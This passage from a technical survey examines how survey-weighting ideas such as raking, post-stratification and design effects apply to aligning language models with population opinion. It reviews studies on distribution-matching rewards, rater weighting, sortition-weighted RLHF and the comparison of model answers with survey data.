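| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% |

Some of this loss would occur even if the model became no worse in any language. Suppose a model solves 40% of problems in Python and 30% in each of the other four languages. Switching from Python alone to equal use of all five languages lowers its score from 40% to 32%. Kulkarni and colleagues couldn't separate this effect from a real loss of skill, because the model chose which problems to answer in which language. Accuracy ranged from 0.2 points lower to 10.4 points higher than before reinforcement learning, so the target reduced the improvement in accuracy but almost never caused a net loss.

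They also compared four measures of distance to the target, and the choice mattered more than it usually does in surveys. On the uneven programming target, training with squared distance left a mismatch about 16 times as large as training with KL divergence measured from the model to the target. The likely reason is that the measures differ in how strongly they reward a category that has become scarce. If a category with a target of 20% has fallen to 1%, the reward from squared distance is 0.19. The reward from KL divergence in the other direction, from the target to the model, is 19 (the target share divided by the actual share, minus 1). No measure was best throughout, but squared distance was usually the worst.

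Missing categories were a problem from the start. The base model wrote nearly all its maths in English and nearly all its programs in Python, so Kulkarni and colleagues first trained it on examples in all five languages. They did not try the reward without this step, so we don't know whether reweighting alone would have failed. Even with this training, a wanted language fell below 2% in some runs. When all 16 answers in a group are in the same language, they all get the same frequency reward, so the reward has no effect and can't bring a missing language back.

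*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) presents a theory of such methods in which training alternates between choosing a target distribution of answers and moving the model towards it. When the distribution of answers must belong to a permitted set, the target is the member of that set closest in KL divergence to the model's current distribution. Choosing this closest distribution is also the central step in raking. A sequel, *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026), addresses the bias that arises when a method estimates the current distribution from a small group of answers.

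### Tuning on measured opinions

Polling organisations have published thousands of survey results that developers can use as targets for matching a model's answers to a population's. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built SubPOP, a dataset of 22 American groups' answers to 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center's panel surveys. They trained the model to give each answer option a probability equal to its share of a group's answers to that question, using the KL divergence from the survey's distribution to the model's as the loss.

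They tested four models on Pew questions about topics outside the training set, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The Wasserstein distance in the table accounts for the order of the options, so mistaking "very likely" for "somewhat likely" increases the distance less than mistaking it for "very unlikely".

| | Pew, best prompt | Pew, tuned | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, tuned |
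|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

An even split over the options would score 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the others, so prompting the smallest model was hardly better than that. Two samples of real people differ by about 0.03. Suh and colleagues report a 32–46% improvement on the Pew questions, though the averages in the table come to 32–40%. The prompts described the group in one of three ways or supplied five similar questions with their answers. Suh and colleagues also tried combining several models, each tuned on text from a different community. This method was better than plain prompting at picking the most popular answer, but it matched the full distribution worse than an even split did.

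Tuning closed between 38% and 54% of the gap between the smallest model and real samples for each of the 22 groups. It did nearly as well for groups absent from training, closing an average of 45% of the gap for age groups and 43% for other new groups. Tuning could produce both results without teaching the model anything about groups if it moved every prediction towards typical American opinion. Suh and colleagues tested this by asking the model for one group's answers and comparing them with another group's. In real surveys, people with very different levels of education disagree more than people with similar levels. The tuned model reproduced this pattern across six levels of education after training on only two, but the untuned model did not. So at least some of the improvement is specific to the group.

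More data would help only slowly, since a quarter of the dataset already gave about three-quarters of the improvement. Extending the trend, Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07, or about 80,000 questions at the present number of groups. The training also targets each question separately, so it doesn't directly teach the model how one person's answers to different questions are related.

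In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained models on a much wider mixture of more than 90 tasks, including opinion surveys, individual people's ratings, random draws and poems. Each training example describes a task and then lists several outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict each output in turn. They applied the method to three models that had only been pretrained, and tested them on seven datasets from other sources.

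Across 21 model–dataset pairs, the model trained with Spectrum Tuning matched the target distribution better than the pretrained model in 10, equally well in 10, and worse in 1. The makers' own instruction-tuned versions were further from the target than the pretrained models in 20 of the 21. For example, on questions about global opinion, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric variant of KL divergence) from the target was 0.094 for pretrained Gemma, 0.270 for the instruction-tuned version, and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning. The instruction-tuned models' greater distance from the target fits the hypothesis that preference tuning narrows the spread of opinion, but these models go through several kinds of training, and the comparison can't show which is responsible.

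The tuned Gemma also gave more varied answers. In tasks with many correct answers, such as generating items that fit a description, it produced about 40 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with 6 for the better of the two other versions.

The side effects of training depend on which model it starts from. The models that Sorensen and colleagues trained from pretrained weights did about as well on general benchmarks as the pretrained models and generally worse than the instruction-tuned ones. They also often ignored requests such as answering in five words. Arabi and colleagues found large losses from supervised training, partly because they began with an instruction-tuned model, which had more ability to lose. When Sorensen and colleagues started from instruction-tuned weights, their models matched the target distributions equally well on average, at 0.069, so it is worth asking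 how much of the original helpfulness such a model keeps.

### Correcting the answers and leaving the model alone

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*. They collected distributions of answers from 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys, one on attitudes to science, one American and one worldwide. They got each distribution either by asking the model to write out percentages or by collecting several single answers. They then fitted a regression to predict the share of people who chose an option from the model's probability for it. This corrects only the totals, as a pollster's weights do.

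On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the correction raised the main models' average score from 80 to 85 when they had written out percentages, and from 64 to 85 when they had given single answers. It improved the match in 95% of settings, with an average gain of 16.3% across all settings. Describing the group in the prompt had no consistent effect.

The correction raised the score for Central Africa from 70 to 81, but lowered it from 86 to 83 for Australia and New Zealand and from 86 to 84 for Northern Europe. Because the same regression was applied to every group, it could correct errors the groups shared, but only by making some good predictions worse. The test used new questions but the same groups, with only four to six examples per group, so few of the individual changes are statistically reliable.

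The regression also corrects each probability separately. If a model gives two options 20% each and the public gives them 50% and 10%, the regression gives both options the same corrected value. It can make a distribution flatter or sharper, but it can't move support between options that the model rated equally.

In the worldwide survey, the correction may only have flattened the models' answer distributions. Claude, Llama and Mistral started from different scores, but after correction all three scored exactly 82.2 for people with high incomes, 80.2 for middle incomes and 82.4 for low incomes. These identical scores suggest that the regression had stopped using the models' answers and was returning much the same distribution for each question, perhaps an even split. Kambhatla and colleagues found that one to ten example distributions were usually enough to train the correction, as one would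 also expect if there were little to learn beyond how far to flatten. Comparing the corrected answers with an even split, as Suh and colleagues did for theirs, would show how much the language model had contributed.

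## Experiments that weight the people whose judgements train a model

The methods covered so far set a target for the outputs. But much of a model's behaviour comes from raters' judgements, and the raters developers can easily hire differ from the public in age, education and nationality. A developer who knows how they differ can weight them as a pollster weights respondents. As an earlier example showed, such weights don't by themselves make a model's answers proportional to the population's. The experiments in this section test the more basic question of whether changing whose judgements count affects the trained model at all.

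### Copying under-represented raters

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied post-stratification to simulated raters. They began with 3,000 tweets and took 12 real judgements of each, on whether it was offensive and whether it was hate speech. They then invented a population with equal numbers of two types of rater. Type A raters are less likely than the real annotators to call a tweet offensive, and type B raters are more likely to, by the same number of percentage points, which the researchers varied from 5 to 30. At 20 points, a tweet that 40% of the real annotators called offensive has a 20% chance of getting that label from a type A rater and a 60% chance from a type B rater.

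| Training set | Type A ratings per tweet | Type B ratings per tweet | Average error in a tweet's share of "offensive" ratings, at 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 | −10 points |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 | −15 points |
| Adjusted | 6 | 3, plus a copy of each | 0 |

In the unbalanced set, type A raters supply two-thirds of the ratings but make up half the population, so their weight is 0.75. Type B raters get a weight of 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so Eckman and colleagues kept the type A ratings unchanged and copied each type B rating once. They call the method Population-Aligned Instance Replication, or PAIR. If two of the six type A raters and all three type B raters call a tweet offensive, copying raises the tweet's share of "offensive" ratings from 56% to 67%.

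Copying works with any training program, but it requires whole-number weights. The weights from the raked table of 100 respondents (0.60, 1.29, 0.79 and 1.71) would round to 1, 1, 1 and 2. Multiplying them by ten first would give 6, 13, 8 and 17 copies, which is accurate enough but makes the training set ten times as large.

Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, as a classifier on each set and compared its predicted probability for each test tweet with the share of the original annotators who had chosen the label. For offensive language, the adjusted set did about as well as the representative one however far apart the two types were, while the errors from the unbalanced sets grew with the difference. But F1, a standard accuracy score that depends only on the model's final yes or no, was much the same for all four sets, so a developer who checked only F1 would have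 concluded that the mix of raters didn't matter. If a model's probability for a tweet falls from 80% to 70%, its answer is still yes.

For hate speech, copying brought no clear gain in either measure. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to both the rarity of positive judgements, which made up only about 17% of the total, and the design of their simulation. The design may matter more. A probability can't fall below zero, so when no real annotator called a tweet hate speech, the simulation can't lower the probability for type A raters but still raises it for type B raters. With a difference of 20 points, the simulated population's share for such a tweet is 10%, but the test still counted 0% as correct. A pool with too few type B raters averages 7%, which is closer to 0%, so it looks more accurate than a representative pool. This would explain why every other set scored better than the representative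 one across the middle of the range. On tweets that had divided the real annotators about evenly, where the floor has no effect, the adjusted set showed signs of beating the unbalanced ones for hate speech too.

This experiment tests only mild weights. By Kish's formula, the nine ratings of each tweet have an effective size of eight. With eight type A raters and one type B rater, the weights would be 0.56 and 4.5, the effective size would fall to 3.6, and one person's rating, including any mistake, would carry half of the total weight on each tweet. The simulation also guarantees that the type B raters in the pool resemble all other type B people, an assumption that failed in the 2020 election polls. With real raters, as in surveys, weighting reduces bias only if the weighting variables are related to the answers, so a developer first has to find out which characteristics affect the ratings.

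### A panel of 145 against a weighted pool of 1,394

*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses data from real raters. Its method is based on sortition, which citizens' assemblies use to choose their members by a lottery among panels that meet certain quotas. The raters came from PRISM, a public dataset of people's preferences between model responses, along with their demographics. After processing, the dataset contained 57,750 preference pairs from 1,394 people.

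The first version of the study, from February 2026, set quotas on seven attributes to match American adults. Each quota allowed a deviation of up to 10% of its size, like the tolerance bands used in surveys when targets conflict. Ambiguous categories were labelled "slack" and had no quota. Many different panels of 145 people could meet these rules. The LEXIMIN algorithm builds a lottery over such panels, setting the odds so that the person least likely to be selected has as high a chance as possible.

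Sana and colleagues used this lottery in two ways. For the "hard panel", they drew one panel of 145 and trained only on its judgements. For the "soft panel", they kept everyone and weighted each rater by the chance of selection, $\pi_i$. Both schemes also gave every rater the same total influence, however many judgements that person had supplied. Let $L_i$ be a rater's average loss and $k$ the panel size. Averaging the panel's loss over all the panels $S$ in the lottery gives

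$$\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i\right] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

because each rater appears in the sum with probability $\pi_i$. The right-hand side is the weighted loss of the soft panel. The two schemes therefore have the same objective on average, and any one panel is a random approximation to the weighted pool.

The weighted pool should also be at least as precise. The selection chances add up to $k$, and none is above 1, so the sum of their squares is at most $k$. Kish's formula then gives

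$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k^2}{\sum_i \pi_i^2} \ge k$$

so the weighted raters are worth at least 145 equally weighted ones. They would be worth exactly 145 only if every rater were certain to be in or out. Nothing in survey theory gives the panel an advantage.

Yet training on the panel's judgements worked better than training on the weighted pool's. Sana and colleagues tuned Llama models with Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) and tested them against a constitution of 75 clauses that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. At 8 billion parameters, the model trained on the panel gave better answers than the one trained on the unweighted pool in 61.8% of comparisons, while the model trained on the weighted pool did so in 52.0%. The comparison also included a ready-made subset of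 230 PRISM raters chosen to represent the United States.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Passes over the data | Rival answers beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel (weighted pool) | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Unweighted pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No tuning | – | – | 0 | 1.49 |

### Why the smaller panel might have won

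One possible explanation is luck in the draw, because the study drew only one panel, and a different 145 people might have produced a better or worse model. The 95% confidence interval for the panel's win rate, 60.2% to 63.4%, doesn't account for this, because it comes from resampling the judge's rankings of the same trained models. The order was the same for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, but if both sizes learned from the same panel, this agreement doesn't rule out luck in the draw.

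The number of passes fits the results better. Every model got the same number of training updates, so the models with less data saw it more often, and the final ranking follows the number of passes, apart from the small gap between the two models with two passes. Sana and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the smaller datasets had changed the model more. They stopped training on the smaller datasets once the parameters had moved about as far as in the larger runs. The order stayed the same, and the panel's lead over the unweighted pool shrank only from 0.53 rival answers to 0.50. The check rules out larger changes to the model as the explanation, but not repetition, because the panel's data still got about 12 passes and the US subset about 7, against 2 for the full pool.

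It is unclear whether repetition would help. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that when 8-billion-parameter models were fine-tuned, the loss on new examples was lowest at about two passes and then rose as the models overfitted, but a judge's scores for the task rose and then held steady. This suggests that ten extra passes should do little for judged quality. However, Sana and colleagues started from models that had only been pretrained and still had to learn how to answer a question in a chat, and a judge may reward fluent answers whatever values they express. Training one more model on 145 raters picked at random, with the same number of passes, would separate the effect of repetition from that of the quotas.

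GPT-5.2's own preferences may also have affected the results. Its five rankings of the same answers agreed well, but they could share a bias. The longer of two answers won 53.7% of the time, a bigger advantage than the weighted pool's 52.0% over the unweighted one. A small difference in average length could therefore account for a good part of the weighted pool's gain, though it matters little for the panel's much larger lead. The weighted pool's gain may also come partly from giving each rater equal influence, which the unweighted baseline apparently didn't do.

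The panel members' nationalities make it harder to credit the quotas for the panel's results. The panel matched American adults on its seven attributes to within 4.4 percentage points, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the PRISM sample from the United States, and another 27 were in the British one. A sample can match its margins in this way while drawing on the wrong population. The subset chosen to represent the United States should have had the advantage if models did well on an American constitution because their raters resembled Americans, but it lost to the panel in 57.6% of comparisons. Sana and colleagues suggest that LEXIMIN gave better coverage of rare combinations of attributes. The number of passes explains the same result regardless of who the raters were.

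The weights may also have had less effect than intended during training. Sana and colleagues divided by the sum of the weights within each small batch, to keep the updates a similar size. If half of the pairs have a weight of 3 and the other half a weight of 1, the first half should have 75% of the influence. It gets about 74% with batches of 32 pairs, but only 62.5% with batches of two, and 50% with batches of one, where the weight cancels out. The study's batches held about 32 pairs, so little of the effect would be lost unless the program processed them in smaller pieces and normalised each piece separately.

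Small batches cause a further problem even without this normalisation. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that copying examples and weighting them are equivalent when each update uses all the data, but not when it uses a random batch, because the two methods' updates then vary by different amounts. For example, raising a group from 1% to half of the total requires a weight of 50. About 72% of batches of 32 contain no member of the group, and when a batch contains one, that example supplies about three-quarters of the update. Copying puts about 16 members in every batch. The soft panel's weights were less extreme, since none could exceed 9.6 times the average (1,394 divided by 145).

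The study's version for the machine-learning conference ICML adds a second preference dataset and tests other panel sizes and weighting functions. It reports that the benefit of sortition depends on the dataset. The panel did best on PRISM, but weighting was more competitive where selecting a panel meant discarding much higher-quality data. That fits survey theory better than the first result did, since on PRISM the panel discards 90% of the judgements.

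### Many judgements from one rater

A panel of 145 people supplied 5,737 preference pairs, but these carry less information than 5,737 independent judgements would. A rater who likes short answers will tend to prefer them every time, so one rater's judgements resemble each other. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the correlation between two judgements by the same rater. It is 0 if knowing one of a rater's judgements doesn't help predict the next, and 1 if all of a rater's judgements are the same.

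If each of $n$ raters gives $m$ judgements with variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of one rater's judgements has a variance of $m\sigma^2$, plus $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different judgements. The variance of the overall average is therefore

$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n\,m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. With 40 judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so the effective sample size is about one-fifth of the nominal size.

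Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, spread their judgements more thinly. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five responses each. On any one quality, such as toxicity, this gave slightly fewer judgements than the PRISM panel supplied, but they are worth far more if raters are consistent in their tastes:

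| | Raters | Judgements per rater | Total | Effective size if ρ = 0.1 | Effective size if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, full pool | 1,394 | 41 | 57,750 | 11,500 | 4,400 |
| PRISM, panel | 145 | 40 | 5,737 | 1,200 | 460 |
| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 | 5 | 5,475 | 3,900 | 2,500 |

Asking the same people for more judgements soon does little to improve an estimate of a population's average preference. As $m$ grows, the effective size approaches $n/\rho$, so with a correlation of 0.1, judgements from 145 raters are equivalent to at most 1,450 independent ones. The extra judgements still help a model learn about new prompts and topics.

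Raters' judgements can also be correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same formula to groups of raters who work for one company under the same conditions. With groups of 200, one judgement per rater and a within-group correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 raters give about as much precision as 48 independent ones. They stress that nobody has directly measured this correlation and that the figure is only an illustration. They also distinguish this loss of precision from bias. If stressful work makes a fifth of the judgements 15 points more favourable to comforting answers, the average shifts by 3 points whatever the correlation. Demographic weights would correct that shift only if the affected raters differed from the others on the weighting variables.

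Clustering and unequal weights both reduce precision, and their design effects roughly multiply if the weights are unrelated to the answers. A weighting design effect of 2 and a clustering design effect of 4.9 would leave the full PRISM pool with the precision of about 6,000 independent judgements.

### Weights in networks that fit their training data

The effect of weighting training examples can fade as a neural network trains, whereas a pollster's weights change the estimate no matter how long the calculation runs. Byrd and Lipton (2018) found this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* In one experiment, they trained a network to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with weights as extreme as 256 to 1 in favour of either. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through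 the training data, the weights had no clear relationship to that number. Networks with very different weights gave the same label to 82% of individual test images, about as often as networks with the same weights and different random starting points (78%).

Weights matter when a model has to choose between errors. A straight line through curved data must miss some points, and the weights decide which ones. A large network can fit every training example, so it has no such choice to make. For an example that the network already gets right, the usual loss is roughly $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin, meaning the log-odds that the network gives to the correct label. A weight $w$ changes this to

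$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

so a weight of 256 does the same as taking 5.5 off the margin. That is a lot when margins are around 6. But the loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins, and a fixed handicap of 5.5 matters less and less. Earlier theory about simple networks, which inspired the experiments, says that training ends at the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. That boundary depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of the effect.

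Weights keep their effect when the training data contain contradictory judgements of the same item. No network can fit both a yes and a no for one tweet, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the weighted share of yes answers, such as the 67% in the PAIR example. More training brings the prediction closer to that share. PAIR had at least nine ratings of every tweet, so its weights could keep their effect. In PRISM, raters held their own conversations, so few pairs have judgements from more than one person, and a network could in principle fit them all. DPO's loss has the same form as the one above, so the effect of rater weights on PRISM should fade in a long enough run.

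Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise paraphrases. People usually trained it for three or four passes over the data, but models with extreme weights took more than 100 to settle, so two passes over PRISM would leave the effect of the weights largely intact. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) show how weights affect early training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, it learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In the simplified model they use to explain this, training reaches the same end point with or without weights, and the weights change only the order of learning.

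Evidence from current language models also suggests that weights have an effect in ordinary fine-tuning. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) weights the informative parts of training texts against the boilerplate around them. On one test, giving the two parts equal influence scored about 0.95, while an alternative weighting rule scored 0.91, about the same as ordinary training. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) tests weights that a program chooses to help with a particular task. But these weights improved the model only when the program accounted for how the optimiser rescales each update, and otherwise made it worse. Neither experiment weighted people, and nobody seems to have varied the number of training passes while weighting raters.

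Long training can cancel the benefit of weights and also reduce accuracy on the worst-served group. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that, in long fine-tuning runs on the two datasets with the most uneven classes, this accuracy collapsed under both copying and weighting. The proposed cause is that the model memorises the smallest group, whose few examples it sees very often or with very large weights. Li and colleagues designed their method, Cooldown, with this risk in mind. It copies scarce data heavily at first to speed up learning, then gradually copies it less.

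Another remedy is to remove data from the over-represented group, which is roughly what choosing a panel does. Byrd and Lipton found that removal still had an effect where weighting lost its effect, but it discards information. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) finds that when only a model's last layer is retrained, weighting beats removal by a margin that grows with the ratio of parameters to examples. A further remedy is L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, which restored part of the weights' effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. The size of the effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, so a weight of 2 no longer means that a rater counts twice.

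### Weighting the group that is worst served

Population shares are only one possible basis for weights. A developer can instead ask for the model whose least satisfied group is as satisfied as possible:

$$\max_p\; \min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[r_g(y)]$$

where $r_g$ is group $g$'s reward for an answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) cites methods of this kind, such as MaxMin-RLHF, as one response to the dominance of majority opinion, and proposes proportional answers as another. The rules can lead to very different models. Let 80% of a population approve only of answer A and 20% approve only of answer B:

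| Rule | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average approval, weighted by population share | 100% | 0% |
| Highest approval in the worst-served group | 50% | 50% |
| Proportional to the population | 80% | 20% |

The worst-group rule ignores group size, so it would give B half of the answers even if only 1% of people wanted B. In effect, it gives each of these two groups half of the total weight. This reduces the effective sample size to 64% of the actual number of raters if the smaller group supplies 20% of them, and to 4% if it supplies 1%. When a group has few raters, its measured satisfaction is also imprecise, so it can look like the worst-served group by chance and pull the model towards the opinions of a few people.

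The rule also assumes that groups use the rating scale in the same way. A group that rates every answer a point lower than the others do will look badly served whatever the model does, and the rule will then prioritise only that group. Such differences appeared in the study by Ali and colleagues, where women rated the same responses as more toxic than men did, and White participants rated them as less emotionally aware than Black participants did. Subtracting each group's average rating would remove these differences, but it would also hide cases where a group really was worse served.

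To apply either rule, a developer normally has to know which raters belong to which group. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* avoids this by estimating the mix of opinion from the comparisons themselves. These estimates have to be ranges because the comparisons don't determine the exact mix, just as margins don't determine cells. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, the share who like A best could be anything from 20% to 60%. The method finds which mixes of opinion are possible and builds its policy from those.

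### Training on one group's ratings at a time

Ali and colleagues' experiments give an idea of how much weighting raters could achieve, although they didn't weight their own. The 1,095 participants rated responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each response on average, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers then used DPO to tune seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time, using the same number of ratings from each group they compared. GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

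| Comparison | Quality | Difference between the tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters' minus Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

The choice of raters affects the model consistently enough to show up when Ali and colleagues pooled all seven, but the effects are small. Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, while switching entirely from men's ratings to women's changed it by 0.035, about a seventh as much. If the effect is proportional, raising women's share of the weight from 50% to 60% would change toxicity by 0.0035. Weighting on sex alone can't do much here because raters of the same sex disagree so much with each other. Agreement on toxicity was 0.38 among both women and men, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and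 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The scores also don't measure how well each model serves its own group. Liberal raters were stricter about emotional awareness, and GPT-4o-mini gave the models trained on their ratings higher marks for it. Conservative raters might prefer the models trained on conservatives' ratings. Testing this would require a second round in which each group rated the tuned models.

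What Ali and colleagues did with disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used:

| Treatment of each response's ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

The number of training examples is probably not the main reason that keeping every rating succeeded. Keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many examples as taking one verdict per response, but averaging, which also leaves one verdict per response, did nearly as well. Lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean a closer match to the population, so this experiment can't show which treatment is most representative.

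How disagreements are resolved still matters when weighting raters, because a majority vote taken before weighting can discard the ratings the weights are meant to boost. This happens when two raters from an over-represented group outvote one from an under-represented group. With the weights from the PAIR experiment, 0.75 for each of the two and 1.5 for the third, the vote would be a tie.

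## Comparisons of model answers and simulated populations with survey data

Ali and colleagues had no measure of the public's own answers to compare with their tuned models, but surveys provide one. A researcher puts a survey question to a model, collects its distribution of answers, and measures how far that distribution is from the public's. The result depends on the distance measure, how the researcher obtains the model's distribution, and details such as the order of the answer options.

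### Distance measures

Suppose 30% of a population strongly agree with a statement, 40% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree. The table compares four invented models with this population.

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Total variation | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% | | | | |
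| Model A | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.043 | 0.23 |
| Model B | 10% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.53 |
| Model C | 30% | 60% | 0% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.115 | 0.30 |
| Model D | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.040 | 0.30 |

Total variation is the share of answers that would have to move to match the population, which is a fifth in every case. The Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps they would have to move (here divided by three, the longest possible move), so it penalises model B for turning strong agreement into strong disagreement. Jensen–Shannon divergence is largest for model C, which never gives one of the answers. Chi-square divides each squared gap by the population's share, so it penalises errors on rare answers more heavily. The choice of measure can decide whether a model looks good. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate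 Experts* (2026), which compares models with a survey of security experts, found high agreement on Jensen–Shannon divergence and much worse agreement on chi-square for most models.

Model D is an even split, which requires no knowledge of the question, yet it has the best Jensen–Shannon score of the four. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) encountered the same problem when it ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely the open model OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct matched each one's World Values Survey answers. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Both Mongolian opinion and the model's percentages were spread almost evenly over the options.

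Some studies instead score individual answers, counting how often the model picks the option each person chose. This rewards a model for always giving the most common answer, even when the group is divided. If 60% of a group say yes, a model that always answers yes is right 60% of the time, while one that answers yes for a random 60% of people is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 100 people's answers to 16 questions. Accuracy was between 29% and 42%, slightly better than guessing, and the paper notes that higher accuracy did not guarantee a better-matched distribution.

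*Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, applies the survey's own weights to the human responses before comparing them with the model's. Without these weights, a model could score well by matching the people who answered the survey rather than the public.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA, one of two 2023 datasets that made these comparisons routine, from Pew Research Center surveys. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as 1,498 questions on 15 topics, which Santurkar and colleagues used to compare nine language models with American demographic groups. They found that answers from OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were closer to those of groups that resembled the company's annotators.

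Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. The version that later researchers use has 2,088 questions, with answers from 131 countries. Durmus and colleagues found that models were closer to Western opinion, and that models' probabilities were concentrated on one or two options where people's answers were spread out.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* also describes later work in which models matched survey answers best for the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland and worst for Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. The usual explanation is a lack of training text from those countries. The Mongolian result suggests another, because a country with lopsided opinions will look poorly represented by any model whose answers are close to an even split.

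### Sampled answers and stated percentages

Researchers have three common ways to get a distribution out of a model. They can read off the probabilities it gives to the option letters, ask it to write a string of answers as if from different members of a group, or ask it to state the percentages. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared all three on questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA and on a new survey about books. The table shows the total variation distance between each method's distribution and the real group's answers.

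| | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

An even split scores 0.363. All three models did worse than that on letter probabilities and better on stated percentages. Part of the error in the middle column is chance, because even 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115. GPT-4's letter probabilities were inaccurate mainly because they were too concentrated. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities, cut the distance from 0.550 to 0.273. The same correction hardly helped Llama (0.495 to 0.469), whose probabilities must often have favoured the wrong option.

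Liu and colleagues asked three models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from a given country. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest letter probability. The stated percentages matched the spread of human opinion much better, but the letter probabilities predicted the most popular answer about as well.

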